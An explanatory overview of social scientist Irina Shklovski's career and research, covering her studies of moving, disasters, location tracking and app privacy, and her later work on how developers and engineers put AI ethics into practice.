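# Irina Shklovski: career and research, from the social uses of technology to AI ethics

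## Training and academic posts in the United States, Denmark and Sweden

Irina Shklovski is a social scientist who studies technology. She is Professor of Communication and Computing at the University of Copenhagen and a visiting professor at Linköping University in Sweden. Her early research examined how users of technology keep up relationships through moves and disasters, and what they make of devices that collect data about them. Since about 2017 she has studied the programmers, designers and engineers whom employers and lawmakers now ask to build artificial intelligence responsibly. This work matters to AI ethics because it examines what happens when developers with deadlines have to build the fair or accountable systems that many scholars and committees have described.

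Her doctorate is in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them. UC Irvine's *Human-Computer Interaction* describes research ranging from the architecture of new interactive systems to the social and cultural side of how people take up technology, with methods that include laboratory studies, prototypes and ethnography. Ethnographers spend extended time with a group, watching, taking part and interviewing. An ethnographer of a software team might sit through its meetings and ask about a decision the day after the team made it, whereas a survey would collect only what the developers say about their work in general.

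Shklovski also draws on science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make science and technology and how both shape, and are shaped by, society. Paul Dourish, an informatics professor at Irvine who has written with her, says on his home page that he uses STS and anthropology to examine the settings in which digital practices emerge and change. STS and HCI differ in emphasis. Given a confusing consent screen, for example, an HCI researcher might design a clearer one and test it, while an STS researcher might ask why the company wanted the data and how a click came to count as consent.

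Her recent work connects to AI through the principles-to-practice gap, the distance between general ethical principles for AI and what developers can do with them at work. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, note that more than 80 AI ethics guides were publicly available by mid-2019, yet 2020 still brought numerous news stories about ethically questionable uses of AI. They partly blame theory that is too abstract to be much use to the people who design algorithms. Engineers gave a somewhat different explanation in *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI: Listening to the Engineers*, a report on a hackathon where professional engineers discussed the problem with several organisations, including researchers from Copenhagen's computer science department. According to the report, standards and guidelines are essential but need processes to make sure that somebody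 carries them out, with specialised responsibilities and clear local structures. Better guidance should help a good deal if the problem is abstraction, but much less if the problem is that nobody has the job of acting on it.

### Doctorate and the IT University of Copenhagen

Shklovski received her PhD in human-computer interaction from Carnegie Mellon University in 2007, according to *Irina Shklovski*, her former staff page at the IT University of Copenhagen. Her publications from the next two years link her to the University of California, Irvine. The university record for *Finding community through information and communication technology during disaster events* (Shklovski, Palen and Sutton, 2008) lists the authors' institutions as Irvine and the University of Colorado Boulder. In 2009 she published a study of parole officers and their parolees with Dourish and Janet Vertesi, both then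 at Irvine, and Emily Troshynski of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

That second paper is also the best clue to when she moved to Denmark, since her staff page gives no starting date. The Las Vegas repository's entry for Shklovski, Vertesi and colleagues, *The Commodification of Location* (2009), places her at the "University of Copenhagen". She joined that university only in 2020, so the entry very likely means the IT University of Copenhagen, a separate and much smaller institution whose own research database also holds *The commodification of location*. So she had probably arrived by 2009. (Repositories do sometimes update an author's affiliation after the fact, and universities do add their staff's older papers to their databases, so this is a likely date and not a firm one.)

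At the IT University she was an associate professor in two research groups, Technologies in Practice and Interaction Design. She described herself there as a social scientist working where HCI, information science and communication studies meet. She taught digital media and communication, a course on the network society, and qualitative research methods for students on the games programme.

The newest publication on that staff page dates from 2014, so the page probably shows her interests in the middle of the decade. She was still mainly interested in users. She wanted to know how people fit new technologies into their lives, especially when those lives are under strain, and to challenge the dominant ideas of privacy in discussions of "big data". But she was already working closely with data scientists in universities and companies, exploring how much one can learn from the structure of a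 large social network dataset alone and what qualitative methods can add. Toward the end of her time at the IT University, she coordinated VIRT-EU, a European project on how developers of internet-connected devices deal with ethics.

She was still an associate professor when the University of Copenhagen announced her next post. If the 2009 date is right, she spent about a decade at the IT University, though not necessarily all of it at that rank.

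### A professorship shared by two departments

On 1 March 2020 Shklovski became a professor at the University of Copenhagen, with a post split between computer science and communication. A joint post like this usually means dividing teaching, student supervision and committee work between the departments, and answering to colleagues with different ideas of good research. A computer scientist may expect a working system or a measured improvement, while a communication scholar may expect a close reading of how people understand what they are doing. The post is useful for Shklovski's research on programmers because she works alongside the people who train them. According to her university research profile, she believes that fixing the problems she studies requires changes in how designers and developers are educated.

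The university's announcement, *New professor*, describes what she meant to do with the post. Her research had previously focused on end-users and had now moved to developers, because, in her view, someone who designs a system sets its limits and capabilities and so decides in advance much of what its users can do. The announcement's example is whether clicking "Going" on a Facebook event binds a person in the way that accepting an invitation did twenty years earlier. The button could have contributed to a change in manners even if nobody at the company intended one.

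In the announcement of a new appointment, Shklovski said that the AI ethics principles of the time were "way too abstract", with very little translation into the technical work of writing code, thinking about algorithms and selecting training data. She wanted researchers to look at how and why people had created the data, including the social and economic background. She also held that designers cannot predict every consequence of a new system, so no checklist could catch all harms before release. She proposed finding new ways for developers to reflect on what a system is for. It is harder for a manager to check whether a team has reflected well than whether it has completed a form, and she did not address this problem in the announcement.

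The computer science department she joined had only one female professor, Pernille Bjørn, until about September 2018. In March 2020, the University of Copenhagen's *Happy International Women's Day* introduced Shklovski as one of four women who had since joined Bjørn at that rank. The other three were Marleen de Bruijne, who works on medical image analysis, Christina Lioma, who led the machine learning section, and Katarzyna Wac, who develops technology to measure and improve quality of life. Bjørn and Shklovski later co-authored studies of hybrid work and of what art can contribute to research on the future of work.

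More recent listings mention only the Department of Computer Science. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network in information technology, lists her there as Professor of Communication and Computing, a title that still covers both subjects. It is unclear whether she still has formal duties in the communication department.

### Visiting professor at Linköping

Her second post is a visiting professorship at Tema Genus, the gender studies unit of Linköping University. It is funded by WASP-HS, the humanities and society branch of the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, a large Swedish research programme. WASP-HS runs from 2019 to 2029, according to the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS, 2024). Three Wallenberg family foundations fund it, and Umeå University coordinates it (Umeå University, *WASP-HS*). The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social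 science projects in AI and autonomous systems receive funding* lists plans for a graduate school for up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research groups and support for twelve visiting professors.

A visiting professorship under this programme funds both the professor and a research team at the host university. In October 2022 WASP-HS announced six of them for the following year, each with up to 8.5 million Swedish kronor (about £684,000 at the time). One went to Sarah Cook, a professor of museum studies who went to Umeå. Her grant covered five years from January 2023 and paid for two postdoctoral researchers and some of her collaborators' time as well as her own, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG academic is one of six guest professors at a leading European initiative* (2022). The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has a similar arrangement at Uppsala, where he leads a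 project on alternative futures for AI with colleagues from business studies and from informatics and media, according to Uppsala University's *Mark Coeckelbergh WASP-HS guest professor in Uppsala* (2023).

Shklovski's project at Linköping, "Operationalising ethics for AI: translation, implementation and accountability challenges", runs from 2023 to 2028 with money from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, according to Linköping University's page *Katherine Harrison*. The visiting professorship probably covers the same period, given the five-year terms of Cook's post, and Shklovski was probably one of the six whom WASP-HS announced in 2022.

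Harrison, a senior associate professor at Tema Genus, is the main collaborator there. According to her biography for a talk, *Big promises, big consequences*, she is one of the project's principal investigators. She and Shklovski are the project's two contacts. Hannah Devinney joined as a postdoctoral researcher after writing a doctoral thesis on gender bias in language technologies, according to *Talks and Presentations*, the programme of an event at Uppsala.

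Linköping University's gender studies unit hosts a project on AI development. *Gender studies (TEMAG)* describes the unit's research as starting from questions about identity and difference, nature and culture, and politics and the body. Harrison's work applies such questions to software. She asks whether it matters if a dating site's dropdown menu has no entry for someone's sexual preference, and what follows when engineers decide which data are "valid" because of limits on processing power. In both cases a technical choice determines who fits into the system, perhaps without anyone seeing it as a choice about people. Developers who do not notice such a choice cannot apply a principle of fairness to it.

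Failing to notice is the first of the three problems in the project's title. Linköping University's *Operationalising ethics for AI* breaks the distance between principles and practice into three gaps:

- Translation: technologists struggle to recognise whether something is, or may become, an ethical issue.
- Implementation: a team has recognised an issue but finds it hard to deal with in code, because there are many tools and few clear routes to action.
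- Accountability: companies lack a clear framework for who answers for what, and so do the organisations that commission AI systems, put them in place and use them.

Distinguishing three gaps is more useful than speaking of one, because the remedies differ. Suppose a team building a medical system sees that its training data include few older patients. Training the team to spot ethical issues would not help here, since it has already spotted this one. It may need a method for correcting the data, or someone with the authority to delay the release. The gaps probably also reinforce one another, since people have little reason to look for problems that nobody will have to answer for. The three gaps are the project's starting diagnosis, not a finding, so they do not show how common each gap is or which does the most damage.

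The project examines these gaps through two case studies. One is about explainable AI, or attempts to make the decisions of opaque systems understandable, and covers what developers should explain, to whom and why. The other is about synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates in place of data collected from people or events. The work has taken place at both her universities, with the first workshop on synthetic data in Copenhagen on 16 November 2023 and the second in Linköping on 29 November.

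Shklovski holds both posts in 2026. Linköping University's *Irina Shklovski* listed her as a visiting professor in mid-2026, with the project due to continue for two more years. NetIAS's *Irina Shklovski*, an entry for a 2025–2026 research fellowship, gives the University of Copenhagen as her home institution. The Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, also lists her among its people. This looks like an affiliation rather than a third job, because the centre's *Irina Shklovski* gives the University of Copenhagen as her institution and places her in the computer science department's Section for Human-Centred Computing. Her programme at the centre, "Data Quality for AI", runs from 2026 to 2028.

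## Early research on social ties, disasters and personal data

Shklovski first studied people moving house. A move separates people from their friends on a known date, which makes it easier to see what phones and the internet contribute once visits stop. In July 2004 she gave a talk at Intel Research Seattle about eight families on the West Coast and in Tennessee at various stages of moving. This was probably the fieldwork behind Shklovski and Mainwaring's *Exploring technology adoption and use through the lens of residential mobility* (2005). A blogger who heard the talk noted that moving led people to buy mobile phones and then decide whether they still wanted a landline (djp3, 2004, *Residential Mobility*). The blogger also noted that they bought books about their new towns but no maps, because maps were online.

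The blogger was unimpressed, and thought the study supported only the conclusion that technology affects moves in different ways. That seems fair if the question is whether technology keeps friendships alive, since eight families are too few to answer it. Shklovski continued studying the subject for her doctorate, which she outlined in *Residential mobility, technology & social ties* (2006), and worked on much larger surveys with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon and Jonathon Cummings of Duke University.

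Shklovski, Kraut and Cummings (2006), in *Routine Patterns of Internet Use and Psychological Well-being*, asked whether people use the internet to cope with the stress of a move. They drew a sample of about 6,000 recent movers from the US Postal Service's change-of-address database. Of these, 1,779 completed a first survey and 1,156 a second one nine months later. Men who felt more depressed shortly after the move went on to use the internet more for entertainment. Women who felt more depressed used it less to communicate with family and friends, so they cut back on contact when they may have needed it most. (The researchers did not ask how anyone had felt before the move, because people remember habits better than moods. The survey therefore could not show how far the move itself had caused the depression.)

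In *Keeping in touch by technology* (2008), the same three researchers surveyed 900 movers three times about 1,892 friendships. Friendships declined when email dropped off after the move, but more email did not make them deeper or bring more support. Phone calls were associated with closer friendships and more support. The researchers treated the move as a natural experiment because it gave everyone a reason to change how they kept in touch. But movers still chose whom to call, so some of the calls may have resulted from a growing friendship rather than caused it.

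### Wildfires and Hurricane Katrina

Disasters also force people to leave home, usually with no time to prepare and little news of what they have left behind. In *Finding community through information and communication technology in disaster response* (2008), Shklovski, Palen and Sutton studied how residents looked for information during the Southern California wildfires of October 2007. Shklovski interviewed evacuees where they had taken shelter about how they shared news and which news they valued most. The team then distributed an online survey through social networks and community forums, according to Sutton's account in Government Technology's *Emergency Managers Should Learn From Web*. They found that people used technology to turn towards their local community, and to gather and share information that anyone could use. Sutton acknowledged that the survey did not represent the whole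 population. Recruiting through community forums would also tend to find the people most inclined to use them.

In *Technology Adoption and Use in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2010), Shklovski, Burke, Sara Kiesler and Kraut studied whether communication technology helped New Orleans musicians recover their personal ties and sense of community. They interviewed 34 musicians and six music professionals in spring 2006, about eight months after the storm, and 33 of the 40 again a year later.

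In the first days, phones with a New Orleans area code could not receive calls, but text messages got through, so many of the musicians learned to text. Television kept showing wrecked houses, but the musicians could not learn from it whether their own street was under water. They looked at satellite photographs to see whether the flood had reached the level of the parked cars, and more than half used the local newspaper's neighbourhood message boards. Two musicians with a small web business set up a page where friends could register their whereabouts, and it soon listed 500 to 600 people.

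By 2007 more than half of the musicians used the new ways of communicating in daily life, while nearly a third had stopped texting. Those who had returned to New Orleans found work and kept up with friends mainly in person. Those still living elsewhere read the mailing lists and listened to the local radio station online, but felt that they had lost their place in the music scene. Online contact had helped hold the community together during the evacuation, but it was a poor substitute for living in the city. The researchers chose musicians partly because they are so attached to the place, so the result may not hold for everyone. Accountants, for example, might miss New Orleans just as much but still keep their clients after moving away.

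### Location data and the internet in Kazakhstan

Parolees with a tracking device do not decide for themselves what to tell other people, whereas the movers and evacuees mostly did. In a 2009 paper on parole officers and parolees, Shklovski and colleagues examined how location technology affects an already unequal relationship. The parolees came under closer discipline, but the officers also acquired new responsibilities. *Mobile Technologies and the Spatiotemporal Configuration of Institutional Practice* (Shklovski, Troshynski and Dourish, 2015) returned to the subject with a study of GPS monitoring in California. It found that a digital record of movements creates new forms of accountability and requires new kinds of interpretation. A dot near a school, for example, might be a parolee loitering or waiting for a bus, and an officer who has the record may have to answer for ignoring it. This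 research was an early sign of Shklovski's interest in what data allow one person to demand of another.

She was also studying internet use under an authoritarian government, in Kazakhstan. Shklovski and Struthers's *Of States and Borders on the Internet* (2010) found from interviews that ordinary users noticed whether a website had a national address, and thought of their online activity as happening inside or outside their country. Shklovski and Valtysson's *Secretly Political* (2012) found that some public life formed on an online discussion forum despite censorship. Shklovski conducted 38 interviews during two months of fieldwork in 2009 and 2010, and followed the forum for over a year. It had nearly 350,000 active users and banned political discussion. Members organised roadside help for stranded drivers and a charity that grew into a formal non-profit. A few later posts in the charity's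 discussions cautiously criticised the state.

### Leaky and creepy apps

Smartphone apps also tracked the location of people who were not serving a criminal sentence and who had, at least formally, agreed to it. In the 2014 paper *Leakiness and Creepiness in App Space*, Shklovski, Mainwaring, Halla Hrund Skúladóttir and Höskuldur Borgthorsson asked how users react when they learn what their apps collect, and whether they then change their behaviour. Their examples were a flashlight app and the game Fruit Ninja. Both requested access to the phone's number and a list of the other apps in use, and the flashlight app also requested the phone's precise location. An analytics company that bought data from both could work out where the owner lived, worked and travelled.

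Researchers call this flow of data "leakage", although Shklovski and colleagues point out that it is usually deliberate and often pays for the app. They keep the word because phone owners think of their phones as private spaces with borders they more or less control, and apps make those borders leaky.

Shklovski and her co-authors use "creepy" to mean an emotional response to a sense of wrongness that is hard to put into words. They explain it with two theories. Irwin Altman argued that people treat certain places and objects as their own territory, and react strongly when someone enters without permission. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that every social setting has norms about which information may go where. A health app may reasonably hold sensitive facts about a user's body, but there is no similar reason for a fruit-slicing game to have the user's phone number.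 Something can be creepy without doing harm, and even a useful advertisement may feel creepy if it shows that a stranger has entered someone's territory.

The researchers interviewed 13 Android users in Iceland and Denmark in February 2013. They first watched each person install an app of their choice. Later in the interview, they had participants scan their phones for trackers and install Fruit Ninja, and explained every permission the game requested. They contacted everyone again three weeks later. They also surveyed 187 people from 12 countries, whom they recruited through Facebook and university mailing lists. Most of the people surveyed were highly educated.

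The interviewees skipped the licence agreement when they installed the first app, although they had been discussing their privacy concerns minutes earlier. The explanation of Fruit Ninja's permissions upset them. One said "I feel deceived", and another compared the game's access to letting people into one's closet. At the end of the survey, 89 people wrote about how they felt. The researchers judged that 50 of them found the tracking disturbing or creepy and only two were unconcerned. Those figures probably overstate the feeling among smartphone users in general, since the respondents had just read where the data went and answering was optional.

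The 13 interviewees changed very little about how they used their phones afterwards. Seven had deleted an app, but it was usually Fruit Ninja, which they had installed only because the researchers asked them to. Nine said they used their phones as before but felt less comfortable doing so. Some said that nothing bad had ever happened to them, or that they wanted the app. Many thought their only option was to give up the phone.

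Shklovski and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness. In the experiment that gave the idea its name, a dog given electric shocks it could not escape later sat through shocks it could have stopped with a simple action. The interviewees likewise ignored the privacy tools the researchers had shown them. But the comparison seems too strong for the survey respondents, about 57% of whom said they had deleted an app and 62% that they had abandoned an installation over privacy concerns. People who do that are still defending themselves. "Resignation", the word in Shklovski's later work, fits them better, because they may refuse a particular app while seeing no way to refuse the arrangement as a whole.

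### CreepyLeaks and the work with John Seberger

The 2014 paper suggested that people might need to feel what their apps were doing. *CreepyLeaks*, from the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a device by Erik Grönvall, a colleague there, that lets users physically feel data leaks. It works with a monitoring app from Athina Markopoulou's team at the University of California, Irvine, which detects leaks such as the phone sending its location to an advertising server. A second app rates how serious the leak is. Two electrodes on the user's body then deliver a small current that makes a muscle contract, and the current is stronger for worse leaks.

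Shklovski and Grönvall tried the device with individuals and demonstrated it in public. In *CreepyLeaks* (2020), they concluded that the public demonstrations were more valuable because an audience could work out a problem together that is hard to grasp alone. According to IT University of Copenhagen's *About Us*, their aims included reflection on the "futility" of making users responsible for managing their data. The device illustrates this because its jolt comes only after the data have gone.

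Shklovski then looked at why the discomfort lasts, with John Seberger and other American colleagues, including Nicholas Nye Wyant and Sameer Patil. For *Empowering Resignation* (Seberger, Llavore and colleagues, 2021), they interviewed 25 people about scenarios involving everyday apps. The participants were resigned to giving up their data but accepted that protecting their privacy was their own job.

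In a larger test with Patil and Emily Swiatek, *Still Creepy After All These Years* (2022), Seberger and Shklovski asked 751 people to imagine using a fictional app that recognises songs. Each participant read one version, in which the app might collect the user's location, suggest more music by the same artists or post the user's listening on Facebook. Some participants could approve or refuse the posts. People who felt more discomfort were less inclined to keep using the app. But when its data practices were vague and seemed normal for an app, discomfort was not enough to put them off. Seberger and colleagues conclude that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps.

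Having control over the app made no difference to people's intentions once the researchers took other factors into account. Shklovski said in University of Copenhagen's *Creepy apps cause emotional stress* (2022) that it did not make them more comfortable either. Participants who thought they understood data practices well were more likely to continue with an invasive app. The study relied on an imaginary app, on what people said they would do, and on participants' ratings of their own understanding. Even so, the results cast doubt on the hope that more settings and better-informed users will solve the problem. They also fit poorly with a warning in the 2014 paper that businesses which took data without first earning users' trust were "ripe for disruption", since eight years later users seemed mostly to have got used to the practice.

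### Whether users simply value the service more

A simpler explanation is that people like the apps more than they dislike the data collection. Researchers call this weighing of benefits against risks the privacy calculus. They often use it to explain the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they value privacy but act as if they do not.

Some of the 2014 evidence fits a cost-benefit account of privacy well. Interviewees deleted a game they did not care about and kept the apps they enjoyed. One Icelander made a plain cost-benefit judgement, refusing to read privacy policies because "my time is simply too valuable". An American respondent called the arrangement "a trade-off for free entertainment".

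Shklovski acknowledges that people make such trades. The 2014 paper describes its participants as pragmatic people who chose an unrestricted phone over the burden of guarding their data. She objects to treating that choice as proof that they do not mind. Most of the interviewees felt worse when they learned the terms of the trade, which should not have happened if they were content with it.

A defender of the privacy calculus could reply that people accept the discomfort because the app is still worth it to them. The two explanations then predict much the same behaviour. One test would be to offer people two equally good apps, only one of which collects their data, and see whether they bother to choose the one that doesn't. The 2014 study made no such comparison, and in 2022 each participant saw only one version of the app. For now, the trade-off explains fairly well which apps people keep,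 while resignation better explains why they still dislike the terms.

The two may also be less opposed than they look. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow regard giving up as a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. On this view, people do weigh benefits and drawbacks, but companies have helped to make resistance seem pointless.

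The disagreement affects what should be done, because clearer terms might be enough if users are happy with the trade they are making. In 2014, Shklovski and colleagues rejected better licence agreements as the solution because people cannot predict what will later happen to their data. In 2022, Shklovski told the University of Copenhagen that shifting responsibility to users "will not work", and that developers and policymakers would have to make the changes. By then she had been studying developers for about five years.

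## How developers deal with ethics at work

After years of interviewing people upset by their apps, Shklovski turned to studying developers because she thought the problems begin when somebody designs a system. When the University of Copenhagen announced her professorship, she said that people expect computer scientists to know right from wrong, although "it's rarely straightforward". This raised the question of what developers do when they are unsure and what would help them.

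### VIRT-EU and the makers of connected devices

Her first large project on the subject was VIRT-EU (Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe), which she coordinated from January 2017 to December 2019. Its budget was just under €2 million, according to the Nexa Center, a Turin research centre that worked on the project. The IT University of Copenhagen's *VIRT-EU* lists five partners besides the university itself: the London School of Economics, Uppsala University, Politecnico di Torino, the Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

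The researchers studied small companies working on the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects that collect data with sensors and send it over a network. They went to industry events in ten countries, concentrated on London and Amsterdam, and followed three start-ups through a four-month business training programme. *Final Report* (Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2019) also describes an analysis of Twitter connections that started from 103 people and organisations in the field. An interest in ethics had no effect on who connected with whom.

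In *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (2019), project researchers Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin drew on more than 100 field visits to describe three positions developers took on ethics. Shklovski was not a co-author. "Disengaged" developers saw little use for ethics beyond obeying the law. "Pragmatists" acted on ethical concerns when customers, regulators or the risk of liability gave them a business reason, and "Idealists" tried to build their values into the product or the company.

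These are positions people take in particular circumstances, not types of character. The co-founder of a sportswear company told the researchers that she would like to think about ethics, but "investors do not care about ethics". Her company was trying to raise enough money to last until the next round of investment. A London group for IoT developers had held nearly 90 meetings in ten years, and ethics had been a topic at only one, when the VIRT-EU team presented its work.

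If money and time keep developers from acting, teaching them moral philosophy will not do much by itself. The project's ethical theory reflects this. It starts from virtue ethics, which concerns what a good person would do, and adds the capabilities approach, which concerns what people are able to do in their circumstances, and care ethics, which concerns their obligations to one another. Shklovski and colleagues combined these to counter a habit of treating ethics as a matter of individual choice and of weighing consequences.

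### An assessment and a set of conversations

Lawyers at Politecnico di Torino developed a privacy, ethical and social impact assessment, or PESIA. Its first part covers data protection and resembles the assessments that companies already knew. The second part uses short cases to introduce questions about ethical and social effects. The lawyers chose the values behind the questions by reading decisions by European courts and data protection authorities. They set no threshold at which a product becomes too risky, because there is no agreed way to measure ethical and social harm.

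People who tried the questionnaire found it too technical and too long. Participants at a London workshop also called it too abstract, the same criticism Shklovski made of AI principles. The Open Rights Group simplified it and made an online version that shows users only the relevant parts. This version can warn developers who report a risky practice without justifying it, but it does not analyse what they write, so it may not warn them about a poor justification.

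The project's other tools were meant to start discussions. In *The ethics of designing smart devices*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, Shklovski said that the toolkit would give developers the language, structure and authority to discuss ethics, and was not "yet another checklist". Her team had reviewed more than 70 existing ethics tools and found that few dealt properly with conflicts between values or with unequal power within a company.

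One early prototype, Bear & Co., made such conflicts hard to avoid. Players joined an imaginary company whose teddy bear delivered voice messages from parents to their children. They first stated their values, then faced a series of dilemmas, each with two options and no right answer. At the end of the "workday" they got a receipt showing how well their decisions matched the values they had stated.

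The Ethical Stack, an online tool, applies the same idea to a real product. A team maps the product's materials, its setting and any outside companies involved, and connects these to the values it wants the product to have. The team then answers questions designed to expose contradictions. For instance, it may say it cares about dignity but also that the device will monitor people in bathrooms. The team then does a paper exercise called "What If Everyone In The World", in which it imagines everybody using the product all the time. A sensor that works outside an office in Berlin may fail in a Norwegian winter, and a product that is harmless among its first buyers may cause harm when everyone uses it.

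There is little evidence that the tools change what companies build. Sessions went well when the researchers ran them in person. Six finalists in a design contest used an early digital tool on their own and found it interesting but slow and hard to apply. Shklovski and colleagues had chosen to put research before publicity, and acknowledged their prototypes needed further development. CORDIS nonetheless calls the toolkit "the new standard" for engaging developers about ethics, a much stronger claim than these tests support.

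### What engineers wanted to hold on to

In September 2020 Shklovski's group at Copenhagen held a two-day online workshop for professional engineers, together with the Association of Nordic Engineers, the DataEthics ThinkDoTank and the engineering body IEEE. This hackathon led to the joint report *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, published in January 2021. Shklovski and Carolina Némethy, an anthropologist on her team, later analysed the discussions in an academic article.

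Most participants who answered a questionnaire beforehand knew of several sets of AI ethics guidelines, but many of these were not in active use. The report attributes this to three gaps, in translation, implementation and accountability, which Shklovski's Linköping project later adopted. The engineers found even their professional codes too vague to translate into choices about the systems they were building. Implementation was difficult even when they agreed on the goal. Everyone wanted AI systems to be explainable, but one engineer described this as a trade-off, because requiring complete explanations would rule out machine learning. The same engineer also raised the problem of accountability, asking "whose fault is that?" when seven teams have worked on a system and it makes mistakes.

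Participants often wanted a human expert to make the final decision in sensitive cases. But they also recognized that people are biased and too slow to check every decision of a system whose main advantage is speed.

They had more confidence in things that engineers already do. Shklovski and Némethy call these familiar practices "nodes of certainty", because they give a team somewhere firm to start on an unfamiliar problem. The report describes six:

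- Documentation: engineers would record why they made a choice and what the system is for, as well as how it works. A later team could then see that a robot was designed for elderly care and may not suit a nursery.
- Testing: there would be public tests before release and further checks afterwards, because some AI systems change in use.
- Standards: engineers would have agreed norms to work from, especially where a system could do serious harm.
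- Certification: this could cover a person's skills or a product. Participants disagreed about certifying whole companies as "ethically aligned", since a company may change its behaviour after it gets the label.
- Oversight: governments and employers would check that companies follow the rules, with some help from automated monitoring.
- Punitive measures: clearly unethical conduct would have consequences, but honest mistakes would not. The model was aviation, where investigators try to learn from accidents without assigning blame.

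These practices help once somebody has noticed a problem. The engineers also wanted three kinds of "space" for noticing problems and arguing about them. The first was education, at university and during a career. The second was discussion, in workplaces, at events held by outside bodies such as trade unions, and between engineers and politicians. The third was somewhere to raise concerns outside the company hierarchy, with protection for whistleblowers. But the engineers said they already had no time for ethics, so these spaces would depend on employers or outside bodies to provide them.

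### Why certainty is not enough

Most of the six nodes could turn into the kind of checklist Shklovski distrusts. A team might complete its documentation, pass its tests and conclude that it had dealt with ethics. The report also warns that people who trust an AI system more may examine it less.

Shklovski and Némethy therefore want room for doubt alongside the nodes of certainty. They see questioning what everyone accepts as the process of ethics itself. Technology and society keep changing, so somebody has to keep asking whether last year's standard still makes sense. They borrow the Russian word *nezavershennost*, roughly "unfinishedness". On this view, ethics is work that a team continues for as long as it builds things.

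A manager could reasonably object that a product has to ship at some point. The nodes are a partial answer, since they let a team act on what it knows now and return to the question later. But they don't show when a team has doubted enough, and I suspect no general rule could.

### The exam algorithm

The workshop also used the "What If Everyone In The World" exercise. One group discussed using algorithms to predict students' grades, and its examples included the British exam controversy of 2020. The government had cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic. In England, the regulator combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results, and lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

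The report lists the exercise's questions but not the group's answers, so the answers here are only an illustration. Suppose every school in the world used the algorithm every year.

In a single year, the algorithm most obviously harms excellent pupils at schools with poor past results. The developers might have overlooked a further problem with using it permanently. The "past results" would soon be grades that the algorithm itself had produced, so a school that improved its teaching would have trouble showing it. The exercise is good at finding effects like this, which a test on one year's data would not reveal.

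The nodes of certainty suggest some principles or guidelines that might have prevented the harm, such as a public test before results day and a record of why the designers gave so much weight to a school's history. An appeal process could help individual pupils.

It is harder to say whose job it was to think of this and who should answer to whom. The statisticians could have predicted which pupils would lose out, but they were working towards an official aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years. Whether that aim justified unfairness to some pupils was a political decision. Doing the exercise can help a team recognise that it faces such a decision, but does not give the team the authority to make it.

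### Moral stress in a city's technical team

*Why do we do this?* (2025) looks at what happens to people who take these questions seriously. Sonja Rattay, a doctoral researcher at Copenhagen, led the study and did the fieldwork. Her co-authors were Ville Vakkuri of the University of Vaasa, Marco Rozendaal of TU Delft and Shklovski. The main funder was DCODE, an EU doctoral network.

In autumn 2023 Rattay joined two technical teams in the government of a large, unnamed European city. Over about three months, she spent five weeks there in person and attended meetings online before and after. The study includes 13 formal interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other meetings. Rattay also worked as a designer on one of the projects, a route planner for people with limited mobility. The paper focuses on one team with five core members and uses pseudonyms for them.

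About five years earlier the city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data. Its ethics experts then created a toolkit to help teams apply it. A team gathers around a poster the size of a tablecloth and goes through four steps:

1. The team members agree on what the project is and whom it is for.
2. They answer questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. They rate themselves on each value and list the risks where they score badly.
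4. They think of ways to reduce the risks, choose the most important and write a short brief to hang up by their desks.

The team used the toolkit willingly and kept using it, but its members were often anxious and frustrated, and suspected they were doing it wrong. Rattay and colleagues explain this as moral stress, a term from management research for the anxiety and unrest people feel when they doubt whether they can meet their moral obligations. Researchers have studied a similar problem among nurses, who may know what a patient needs but lack the time or authority to provide it.

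"Nadine", a data scientist who had agreed to look after the ethics work, carried much of the burden within the team. She turned ideas from the workshops into tasks on the team's ordinary to-do list, since nobody would otherwise do them. This is an example of a node of certainty, and her colleagues appreciated it. But she had to decide what each idea required. On her own initiative, she added to one task that a designer should take part, because she worried that someone would forget. She disliked her title, which was similar to "ethics owner", and said "It feels heavy". The team routinely reviewed one another's work and talked openly, which relieved some of the pressure.

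The wider organisation gave the team less support. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments wanted AI, and senior managers asked for an internal version. The team kept asking who it was for and why they were building it. City lawyers could judge whether a project was legal, but the workshops had taught the team to notice when something was legal but still seemed wrong. A manager would make the final decision, so team members felt responsible for risks they had no power to remove.

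The developers also worried about what residents or other officials outside the organisation might do with their work. They had built a computer vision model to measure how much of the width of the city's pavements is left free by trees, poles and parked bicycles, which wheelchair users need to know. The team realised that the same model could find badly parked bikes and misplaced flowerpots. The city could use it to fine people whose flowerpots were in nobody's way, or to fine cyclists without providing a better place to leave their bikes. "Paul", an AI specialist, recalled thinking, "should we even do this?"

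Nadine had a different worry about the route planner. A good app for avoiding inaccessible streets, she feared, would make it easier for other departments to leave the streets as they were. The team decided to share its data on obstacles with officials, but it had no control over whether the pavements were rebuilt.

### How far one committed team can take the argument

Both the workshop and the city study relied on people who already cared about AI ethics. The engineers had volunteered to spend two days discussing it. Rattay and colleagues chose to write about the team that had stayed with the toolkit, and they had no comparison group. The team had known the manifesto for about six months when the fieldwork began, so Rattay could not observe its members before they encountered it. Some of their stress may have come from the rush to adopt AI, or from being conscientious people in a large bureaucracy.

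The authors reply that this was a best case. The city had spent years on its toolkit, and the team was kind, open and willing. If the organisation still could not deal with the stress, places with less goodwill will probably struggle too. This is a good argument about support, but a weaker one about how common moral stress is, because a team that cares less may also feel less guilty about what the toolkit reveals.

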